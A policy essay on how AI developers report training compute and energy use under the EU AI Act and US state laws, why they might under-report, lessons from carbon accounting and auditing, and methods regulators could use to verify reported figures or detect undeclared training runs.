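| AI Act, Article 52 | above 10^25, the developer must notify | European Commission, within two weeks |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | above 10^26, the developer had to report its training activities | Commerce Department, which also received the computing power of large clusters |
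| California, SB 53 | above 10^26, safety duties apply | nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | above 10^26, safety duties apply | nobody |

In both states, the developer decides whether its model is above the threshold, and no official routinely sees the calculation. When a company publishes no report for a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was below 10^26 operations or the company miscounted. A report doesn't prove that a model was above the threshold either, since companies publish similar documents for smaller models.

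The states also count training compute differently from the EU. California's definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that generates much of its own training text could have a noticeably lower total under California's definition than under the EU's.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order did not itself cancel any state law or specify what developers would have to disclose.

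Members of Congress have proposed laws that would go further. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department detailed information about their systems on request. A bill Senator Markey introduced in 2024 would have set up a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental impacts.

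### Reports from data centres

Since 2024, operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to send figures on energy, water and waste heat to an EU database every year. A data centre used for frontier training is far above this threshold.

The European Commission wants to use such data to rate data centres, and on 21 September it presented a scheme in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). *EU launches energy and water assessment system for data centres* (Kitson, 2026) describes the scheme as a benchmark for authorities, customers and operators. The Commission is also considering minimum standards and is taking comments until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

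Figures exist for each data centre, but the public can see only totals for larger groups. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports has challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the complaint at the end of September.

Even if the EU published every site's consumption, readers couldn't work out how much energy a particular model used. A site that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 million kWh in a year. One training run of the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would account for about a third of that, but the site's total would not separate the run from the site's other work. Large companies may also spread one training run over several sites. And much of the largest AI capacity is in the US, which the EU database doesn't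 cover.

### What companies publish about training compute

Frontier developers used to be more open about compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM reported 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP and included an estimate of emissions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Most leading American companies have since kept the same details secret.

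The developers that publish both parameter counts and the amount of training data are mainly those that let others download their models. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so publishing that number reveals nothing new, though the developer can still withhold how much data it used. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek also reported 2.8 million chip-hours and said its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

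Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how many of 100 items of information they disclose about one leading model each. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which had new questions and included DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, published none of the environmental information the index covers.

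Epoch AI tries to fill the gaps with estimates based on whatever it can find about a model's size, data, hardware or cost, and sometimes on the model's test results. It gives no figure for some models because it has too little information. It grades its confidence in the other estimates, and even the best grade allows for an error of about a factor of three either way. With that grade, the true value behind an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model is above the EU's threshold. The Commission's 30% margin is narrow by comparison, which is a good reason to require the figure from the developer even if nobody can fully verify it.

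### Google's and Mistral's energy disclosures

Several companies published environmental figures in 2025, mostly about using models rather than training them. Google reported in August that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, caused 0.03 g of CO2e and consumed 0.26 ml of water. The energy figure, which was for May 2025, would have been 0.10 watt-hours if Google had counted only active AI chips.

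Google's figure excludes training and prompts that produce images or video. It is also a median, not an average, so multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give the total energy used. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth prompt uses 24, the median is 0.24 but the average is about 2.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given an average of about 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query in a June 2025 blog post, but he did not explain the method.

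The French company Mistral did include training in the life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, published in July 2025. It conducted the analysis with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other firms reviewed the results. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused emissions of 20,400 tons of CO2e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Generating a 400-token answer caused emissions of 1.14 g of CO2e.

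This is more informative about training than Google's disclosure, and developers rarely have such figures reviewed. But Mistral didn't disclose kilowatt-hours, chip-hours or training compute, and it combined the emissions from training with those from use. Readers could subtract the emissions from use if they knew how many answers the model had written, but Mistral didn't publish that number.

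## Why a developer might under-report and what company carbon accounts show

Mistral published its footprint voluntarily, and a company that does so can choose the figures that suit it. A legal duty to report limits that choice, but it also gives the developer a reason to under-report, because a high figure can cost it money. Competition organisers have mostly avoided this problem by keeping the stakes low.

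A DCASE team that reported half the energy it used might have impressed a few readers, but it would not have moved up the ranking. If caught, it would have faced some embarrassment in front of colleagues it meets every year. Organisers relied less on self-reporting when the figures mattered more, as in the Frugal AI Challenge and MLPerf. A frontier developer has more at stake than any of these entrants, yet the EU starts from the developer's own report.

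### Four motives

Crossing a compute threshold brings work and delay. Erben and colleagues summarise the AI Act as requiring a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer just over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, could avoid all of these duties by reporting a total 10% lower.

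A developer far above the threshold can't credibly under-report enough to fall below it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI would have had to understate the total fiftyfold to get under the EU's threshold. Anyone who knew roughly how many chips the company had would see that this figure was impossible. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher, which puts them closer to the largest models. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would apply the rules to the right companies, but it would also put more of them near the threshold, where a small understatement could be enough to avoid the rules.

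Developers of the largest models have more reason to keep the figure secret. If a rival learns that a dense model has 500 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it can use the simple formula from the Commission's annex to work out that the developer used about 20 trillion tokens. A developer can protect this information by not publishing the figure. Giving the AI Office a false number would add little protection, unless the developer expects the office to leak what it is told.

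Concern for environmental reputation gives a developer more reason to under-report energy and carbon than compute. *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner on climate* (Webber, 2026) recalls that six years earlier Google was confident it would run entirely on clean electricity by 2030. Google now calls that goal a "moonshot". In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on technology companies to disclose the full footprint of their data centres, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that competition and being publicly traded make companies reluctant to share data. The reputational motive should be weaker for the energy figure on the EU's documentation form, which only authorities see.

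Investors can give a developer a reason to over-report instead. A developer that wants to raise money for chips may benefit from appearing to train on an enormous scale, so it might exaggerate its compute or quote its chips' peak speed as if they always reached it. This offers some protection against under-reporting, because a high figure given to investors would contradict a low one given to the regulator. But claims to investors are often too vague to compare, such as "ten times more compute than our last model" when the last model's compute is unknown.

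### When a false figure pays

A simple condition from the economics of crime describes when misreporting is worthwhile:

gain from misreporting > chance of detection × penalty

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of €30 billion would face a maximum fine under the AI Act of 3% of that, or €900 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is €45 million. A false figure that saved the developer €100 million would therefore be profitable. The chance of detection would have to be above 11% to deter it.

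That calculation uses the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a third of it, the expected fine at a 5% chance of detection would be €15 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 33%. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would give an expected fine of only $50,000 at the same 5% chance.

The condition also suggests that a calculating developer would report a false total just below the threshold for the EU's extra duties. A developer with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP avoids those duties whether it reports 9.9 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24. The first figure is harder to detect as false, and harder to punish because it is within the Commission's 30% margin. A developer could also lawfully stop training just below the threshold, and the AI Office could not tell the two cases apart from the reported figure alone.

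Real companies risk more than a fine, because customers and governments that learned of a false compute figure might also stop trusting the company's safety tests. Many people work on a large training run, and any of them might report a false figure through the AI Office's whistleblower channel. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to verify compute, partly because outsiders have few other ways to check it.

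The chance of detection also builds up over time, because developers have to keep their documentation for ten years. If the 5% is the annual chance of detection, the chance over ten years is about 40%, and the expected fine rises to about €360 million.

The AI Act's fines fall on the developer, but an employee who signs a false figure may lose their job, and executives who give the same figure to investors may face lawsuits. These personal risks could make staff more careful than the formula predicts. But a manager who earns a bonus for an early release may have left by the time the Commission imposes a fine.

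The formula also assumes that someone decides to lie. A total can become too low more gradually if staff settle a dozen unclear questions and each time choose the answer their employer would prefer. Corporate carbon accounts involve many such choices.

### Emissions that technology companies left out

Most companies calculate their carbon footprint under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary standard that divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with the business, from making the parts it buys to running the products it sells.

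Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, examined the 2019 emissions of 56 large technology companies. The companies reported a total of 360 million tons of CO2e. Klaaßen and Stoll calculated 751 million, so the companies had left out 391 million tons, slightly more than half. The median company's corrected footprint was four times its reported one.

They compared each company's public report with its answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data through questionnaires. Half the companies published lower scope 3 emissions than they had given CDP. Among the software and service companies, these differences accounted for about 60% of the missing emissions. The companies already had the higher figures but did not publish them.

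Other omissions came from incomplete calculations. A company might count the emissions of its direct suppliers but not of the firms that supply them. Klaaßen and Stoll found that 15% of the scope 3 figures were incomplete in this way. Companies also left out whole categories. The use of sold products is often one of the largest, and 43% of them gave no figure for it.

Klaaßen and Stoll had to estimate most of what was missing, using the typical emissions of similar companies. When a company's incomplete figure was already higher than that estimate, they kept it. They also counted a category as relevant unless the company stated that it had no emissions there. These choices may make their total somewhat too high, but they can't explain the cases where a company itself gave two different figures.

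The gaps for Microsoft, Google and Apple were under 20%. These companies had made ambitious climate pledges, so concern for reputation doesn't always lead to worse reporting. A company that expects people to examine its figures may put more effort into them. Google's current scope 3 figures still leave out certain food purchases and other goods and services that it considers peripheral to its business or hard to influence, according to ESG Dive. Google states these exclusions in its methodology, so a careful reader can take them into account.

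Training compute should be easier to report completely than scope 3 emissions. Much of scope 3 comes from other companies, which may not have measured it, while a developer trains on machines that it owns or rents and usually has records of their use. This study therefore doesn't show that developers leave out half their compute. But a developer can, like the companies in the study, lower its reported total by leaving out a whole activity, such as generating synthetic data, even if every number it reports is correct.

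### Grid-based and certificate-based emissions

Companies can also calculate the emissions from the same electricity in two ways. The grid-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while the certificate-based method accounts for what the company has contracted to buy. A wind farm, for instance, can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, and the buyer can count a megawatt-hour of its own electricity as clean. Companies can buy "unbundled" certificates separately from the electricity, so a company may run a data centre largely on gas power and still report very low emissions for it.

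The difference is large at the companies that build AI data centres. Microsoft's figures below come from its *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026). Google's figures for 2020 and 2024 come from Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…*, and its 2025 figures come from the assured accounts of its parent company, Alphabet.

| Company and year | Grid-based emissions from electricity (million tons of CO2e) | Certificate-based emissions (million tons of CO2e) |
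|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020 | 4.3 | 0.46 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| Google, 2020 | 5.9 | 0.97 |
| Google, 2024 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.1 | 2.8 |

Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's grid-based emissions more than doubled, while its certificate-based emissions fell by 43%. By 2024, the grid-based figure was 38 times the certificate-based one.

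Microsoft then stopped using unbundled certificates, and its certificate-based emissions rose tenfold in a year, as ESG Dive reported. Its grid-based emissions rose by only 21%. If certificates and contracts had covered the same share of emissions as in 2024, Microsoft would have reported about 0.3 million tons instead of 2.7 million. Its total footprint rose by 25%, from 16.2 to 20.3 million tons, but would have risen by only about 10% without the change in certificates. Purchased energy went from nearly 2% to 13% of that footprint, according to Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026). This counts against the most cynical view of these accounts, because Microsoft had a strong motive to look clean and still made a choice that raised its own figure considerably.

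Google used the certificate-based method to report a 2% fall in its operational emissions in 2025, although its electricity use grew by 37%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Clarity AI (2026), a firm that sells sustainability data, found that reported electricity emissions across companies that depend on data centres were 76% below the grid-based figure, compared with 41% below in 2021.

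"Not greenwashing, but still…" seems a fairer description of this than lying, as some people call it, because the rules allow both methods and Microsoft and Google publish both results. Readers who know where to look can find the higher one. The accusation of lying appears in Futurism's *One Big Lie*, which described a 2024 Guardian estimate that emissions from data centres owned by Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple were about 662% higher than the official figures.

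Trellis found that Amazon's 2025 environmental report contained no figure for total electricity use. Amazon reported a 34% rise in emissions from purchased energy without stating which method it had used, so readers can't convert the figure to the other method or compare it with Google's.

The organisation behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed stricter rules that would require companies to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. A company could then no longer use certificates for solar power generated at noon to cover a data centre's electricity use at midnight. Google began using hourly certificates in 2025, according to Trellis.

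A developer can't lower its training compute count by buying certificates, because no market sells them. It can still lower the total under the Commission's method by publishing its synthetic data. A regulator can guard against this, as with carbon, by asking for the total both with and without the compute used to generate that data.

### What mandatory reporting changed

These carbon accounts are largely voluntary, but the United States has also had a mandatory system, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, since 2010. Industrial sites that emit more than 25,000 tons a year must report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures for each site. The program covers about 8,000 sites and roughly half of American emissions, but it does not limit how much the sites emit.

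Tomar (2023) found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after the EPA began publishing their emissions data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no such effect. Tomar attributes the cuts to companies comparing themselves with their competitors and worrying about future laws. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), Tomar adds that differences in emissions between sites in the same industry shrank by 20–31%, as one would expect if the worst performers were catching up.

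Tomar had little data from before the program. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, avoided this problem by studying power plants, because another federal database already held emissions figures for them, including those below the reporting threshold. They compared how plants above and below the threshold changed between 2004 and 2018.

Plants that had to report cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7% compared with the others, and by 10% if a publicly traded company owned them. But when a company owned plants both above and below the reporting threshold, emissions per megawatt-hour rose by 25–56% at the smaller plants, which did not have to report. In the later journal version of their study, Yang and colleagues found no reduction for companies as a whole, because some had moved emissions from plants in the program to plants outside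 it.

These companies changed what happened at the plants, so their published figures could still be accurate. A developer could respond similarly to a compute threshold by moving work from activities that count toward it to ones that don't, such as training the parent model in distillation. Yang and colleagues could see the companies' shift only because they had data on plants below the threshold. California and New York collect no such data on AI models.

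By contrast, a 2026 conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su, which studied several countries, found that mandatory disclosure reduced scope 3 emissions as well as scopes 1 and 2. This suggests that companies weren't simply moving their emissions to suppliers. Both findings may be right, since it is probably easier for a company to shift production between its own plants than to another company.

If the companies in Tomar's study cut emissions because competitors and the public could compare their figures, then the EU's energy figures may do little to save energy, since only authorities see them.

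Companies also try to influence the counting rules. Under President Biden, the EPA revised how oil and gas companies calculate their methane emissions. One industry consultant predicted that the new method would make some companies' reported emissions four to ten times higher, and another expected an increase of about 16%, according to *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026). The same article reports that companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the reporting program while privately pressing it to weaken the methane rule. AI developers have a similar interest in the Commission's list of exclusions, because a change to it can lower their totals without risking a fine.

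The program may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending reporting for 46 types of source, according to its 2026 fact sheet (EPA, 2026). The agency has postponed the deadline for the 2025 figures to 30 October 2026 without making a final decision on the proposal, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

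### Auditors in Gujarat

Regulators often ask an independent auditor to check a company's figures, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested how much this matters. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

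The plants already had to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The state certified the auditors and could ban those who cheated. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit when the required measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

Duflo and colleagues chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

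- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees against 35,000 for the least accurate.

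At the other plants, the old system continued, and the engineering colleges took repeat measurements at some of these too. The results for dust and soot from boiler chimneys show what the auditors had been doing. The table gives the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
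| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for this pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

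Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator was already using severe penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants. These penalties hadn't produced honest reports because false ones were unlikely to be discovered, as the deterrence condition predicts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little on its own if plants could still bribe them. The new system also didn't get more plants to submit reports, since about 70% did so in both groups in the first year.

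Companies still choose most of the reviewers of their environmental figures. Microsoft (2026) notes in its sustainability report that Deloitte & Touche reviewed some of the data in the company's fact sheet. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small auditor in Gujarat, so false reporting may well be rarer, but the firm still has a reason to keep its client happy. California requires companies in its emissions trading system to use independent, state-accredited verifiers, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Mandatory GHG Reporting*. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but certification alone did not make them honest.

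The experiment resembles compute reporting in one important way, because both have a legal limit and the most attractive false figure is just below it. The researchers in Gujarat had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see that far too many fell just below the limit. Only a few developers train models near any compute threshold, so a regulator could not learn much from a similar cluster of reported figures.

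It would also be harder to find auditors. More than 30 audit firms worked in the two regions each year, enough to assign them at random, while few organisations both know how to examine a frontier training run and have no business ties to developers. A regulator could still choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into. The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineering college could return to the same chimney a week or two later and find much the same smoke. Repeating a frontier training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a second auditor would have to rely on records from the first run.

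## How an outsider can check a reported figure

A regulator that doubts a developer's compute figure can't train the model again, but it can compare the figure with other evidence, such as electricity use, cloud bills and the size of the developer's data centres. If a developer trains a large model and tells nobody, the regulator has no figure to check and first has to discover that the run took place.

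*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared training runs and finding undeclared ones as separate tasks. To check a declared run, an inspector tests whether the model came from the training that the developer describes. To find undeclared runs, the inspector has to account for all other work in known data centres and look for unreported data centres. The paper is about agreements between states, which may put great effort into cheating, but a regulator dealing with companies faces the same two tasks.

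### Comparing estimates of the same run

The easiest check Erben and colleagues describe is to ask the developer for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and see whether they agree. The AI Office can already request most of what it needs for this.

It is hard to decide how large a gap is suspicious. The two methods can differ by a factor of two without any dishonesty, and Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible one. A comparison can therefore catch gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not modest under-reporting. Suppose a developer uses the architecture-based formula and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while an estimate from its hardware records gives 1.3 × 10^25. Only the second figure is above the EU threshold, but the two differ by a factor of 1.4, which is the average gap between the methods.

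The developer also supplies all the inputs, so false but consistent inputs would pass the check. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't detect such fraud, and that direct proof would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. Comparing several developers helps a little, because the regulator has reason to ask why one of them reports half the utilisation that its rivals achieve on the same chips.

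Detailed logs would be harder to falsify than a few totals, but a large run produces an enormous number of them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers submit the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time. A regulator could accept these figures but reserve the right to see the logs for a few days it chooses.

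They also recommend that developers report both when they commit chips to a run, typically three to four weeks before it starts, and when training ends. If the later figure doesn't fit the earlier plan, the developer has to explain what changed.

A regulator can also roughly estimate training compute from the finished model's test results, which requires no confidential information. A model that does unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. But better data, better methods or distillation from a larger model can also explain a good result, so test results can help a regulator decide which developers to question but can't show that a figure is false.

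### From electricity to FLOP

Energy figures, which competitions already collect, can provide a third estimate of training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators divide the energy used in training by the power per chip to get chip-hours, and then apply the hardware-based formula.

Suppose a developer reports 40 gigawatt-hours (40 million kWh) for a run on H100 chips. If each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and utilisation is 40%, the calculation is:

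40 million kWh ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 28.6 million chip-hours

28.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At a utilisation of 30% the result falls to 3.1 × 10^25, and at 50% it rises to 5.1 × 10^25.

The power per chip is uncertain too. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt in practice. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, and Parshall uses 60%, for a total of about 1.6 kilowatts. That estimate is for small sites, many of which would rely on ordinary air conditioning. A large, purpose-built data centre probably needs less, and if its overhead were only 10%, the total would be 1.1 kilowatts. The table gives the compute that 40 million kWh would imply under each assumption, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

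| Power per H100, overhead included | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 kW | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 kW | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1.6 kW | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The highest result is 2.4 times the lowest, so energy is no more precise than the other methods if the regulator has to guess both values. The range applies only if the regulator knows the chip type and number format.

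Energy is a better check on chip-hours than on FLOP, because converting energy to chip-hours doesn't involve utilisation. The EU's documentation form includes both energy and chip-days. If a developer reported 40 million kWh but only 15 million chip-hours, each chip would have drawn 2.7 kilowatts on average. That is too high even with Parshall's highest cooling figure, so the regulator could reasonably suspect that some chip-hours were missing.

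Epoch AI estimates, for example, that training Grok 4 took 310 million kWh and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 1.4 kilowatts and 40% utilisation, that much energy would give about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute estimate is 1.6 times as large, a gap that different assumptions about power, utilisation or number format could easily explain. The two estimates don't confirm each other, though, since both come from Epoch AI and may share assumptions.

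The same problem could arise under the AI Act when a developer estimates its energy consumption from its computing resources. If the AI Office converted that estimate back into chip-hours, it would just get the developer's own number. An energy figure works as a check only if it comes from a meter, preferably one whose readings the power company or the data-centre operator also holds.

According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, while measuring each chip precisely may require changes to the servers and thousands of sensors. But a meter closer to the chips measures their energy use more accurately, because nobody has to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment.

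### How much a power meter can rule out

These calculations assume that the developer runs its chips in the usual way. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much extra work an operator could hide by changing how it used its chips. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's operating conditions, so the same meter reading can correspond to quite different amounts of computation.

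Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and expressed the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. An inspector who trusts the meter and has confirmed the number format still can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. The 1.16 figure is a theoretical upper limit, but the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity in runs that used the same total energy as honest ones.

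An inspector who could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions would reduce the limit to about 34%. With further assumptions about what kind of work an operator would hide, it falls to 5.9%. Kimpson and colleagues write that nobody yet has a usable way to observe the operating conditions, so these lower figures are not yet achievable. They tested single chips and have no equivalent result for a data centre. Total energy is therefore a useful check for mistakes and careless falsehoods, but weak evidence against an operator that designs its whole set-up to defeat the check.

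The pattern of a site's power use over time can also show whether it is training a model at all. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall at the same pace. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in a simulated data centre. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from two power readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

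The rhythm can be disguised, but the method still caught 87% of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise found. In a small test, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%. However, an outsider can't tell from the rhythm how large a run is, and other regular workloads can produce a similar rhythm. The method still needs testing on measurements from a real data centre.

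A sensor close to the chip can distinguish workloads more reliably. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a GPU drew over 23.4 hours. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with it, the program can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

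### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from companies that keep records for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators use these records in two ways, the first of which is to recognise training runs. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks is probably training a large model.

A second check is to estimate the most compute the run could have used. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reports a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it should be able to explain how it used the other 78% of that capacity. Some of the chips may have been running experiments or serving customers, so the estimate is only an upper limit.

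This evidence is stronger than a comparison of the developer's own estimates because the cloud company recorded it for its own purposes and would lose money if it understated the bill. The advantage mostly disappears if the developer and the cloud company are close partners or the same firm, as with Google, which trains its models in its own data centres.

A cloud company also sees only its own share of a customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore suggest that cloud companies share information about large customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. They propose audits of the total FLOP a cloud company supplies to each customer, based on bills, usage data and records of which chips each customer had. To limit the intrusion, the audits could cover only customers above a certain number of chip-hours. Avellar and Grunewald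 designed the scheme for American export controls. They think it could be in place in about a year and rate its likely effectiveness as medium.

European regulators would have trouble getting the records, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They would need help from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. An honest developer could clear itself this way, but one with something to hide could choose not to ask.

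### Finding a run that nobody declared

Cloud companies can also help identify developers that haven't reported anything. A law could require them to establish who their largest customers are, who owns those customers and what they want the chips for, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, included a limited version, which covered foreign customers who trained highly capable models on American cloud services. Avellar and Grunewald point out that such checks work best before a sale and can't monitor what happens afterwards. Companies can also hide their owners behind other firms, and the checks would miss a developer that uses its own data centres.

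For those developers, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of the information is already public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Governments could get the rest by requiring owners to report large clusters, as Biden's order did, or by requiring chip sellers to report large sales. The map would be manageable because few companies have enough chips to train a model above the EU threshold.

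A map shows what an owner could have trained. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site can run about 71,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The site's owner could easily have trained a model above the EU threshold, so the regulator should ask what it did with the chips, which the map doesn't show.

Compute accounting is one possible answer. The owner shows what its chips did all year, and the regulator checks that the total leaves no room for a large undeclared run. The accounts have to be very accurate, because if the owner of the 100-megawatt site failed to account for 5% of those 90 days, the missing capacity would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model above the EU threshold.

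Such accuracy is difficult even for an honest owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares at 10^25 FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated many calculations to save memory. The inspector also has to assume how efficiently the chips worked. Baker and colleagues warn that if the inspector assumes very high efficiency, honest owners may be unable to account for all the compute they supposedly had. If the inspector assumes too low an efficiency, a large run could go unnoticed in the difference between the estimated and actual compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce secure receipts for their work, which an owner could add up and compare with the data centre's capacity.

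Large sites that aren't on the map are hard to hide, and Parshall notes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. Parshall's proposed treaty would restrict much smaller sites. Even 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some 20 American households. Few businesses have such a steady load, so a site with its own electricity meter would stand out.

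There is a precedent in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers stole electricity on a large scale. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. The method can't directly identify chips behind the meter of a much larger consumer. Finding those would require inspections, and in many of Parshall's scenarios the number would be comparable to the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency carries out each year. A regulator looking only for frontier training runs would need far fewer, because such runs normally take place in very large data centres.

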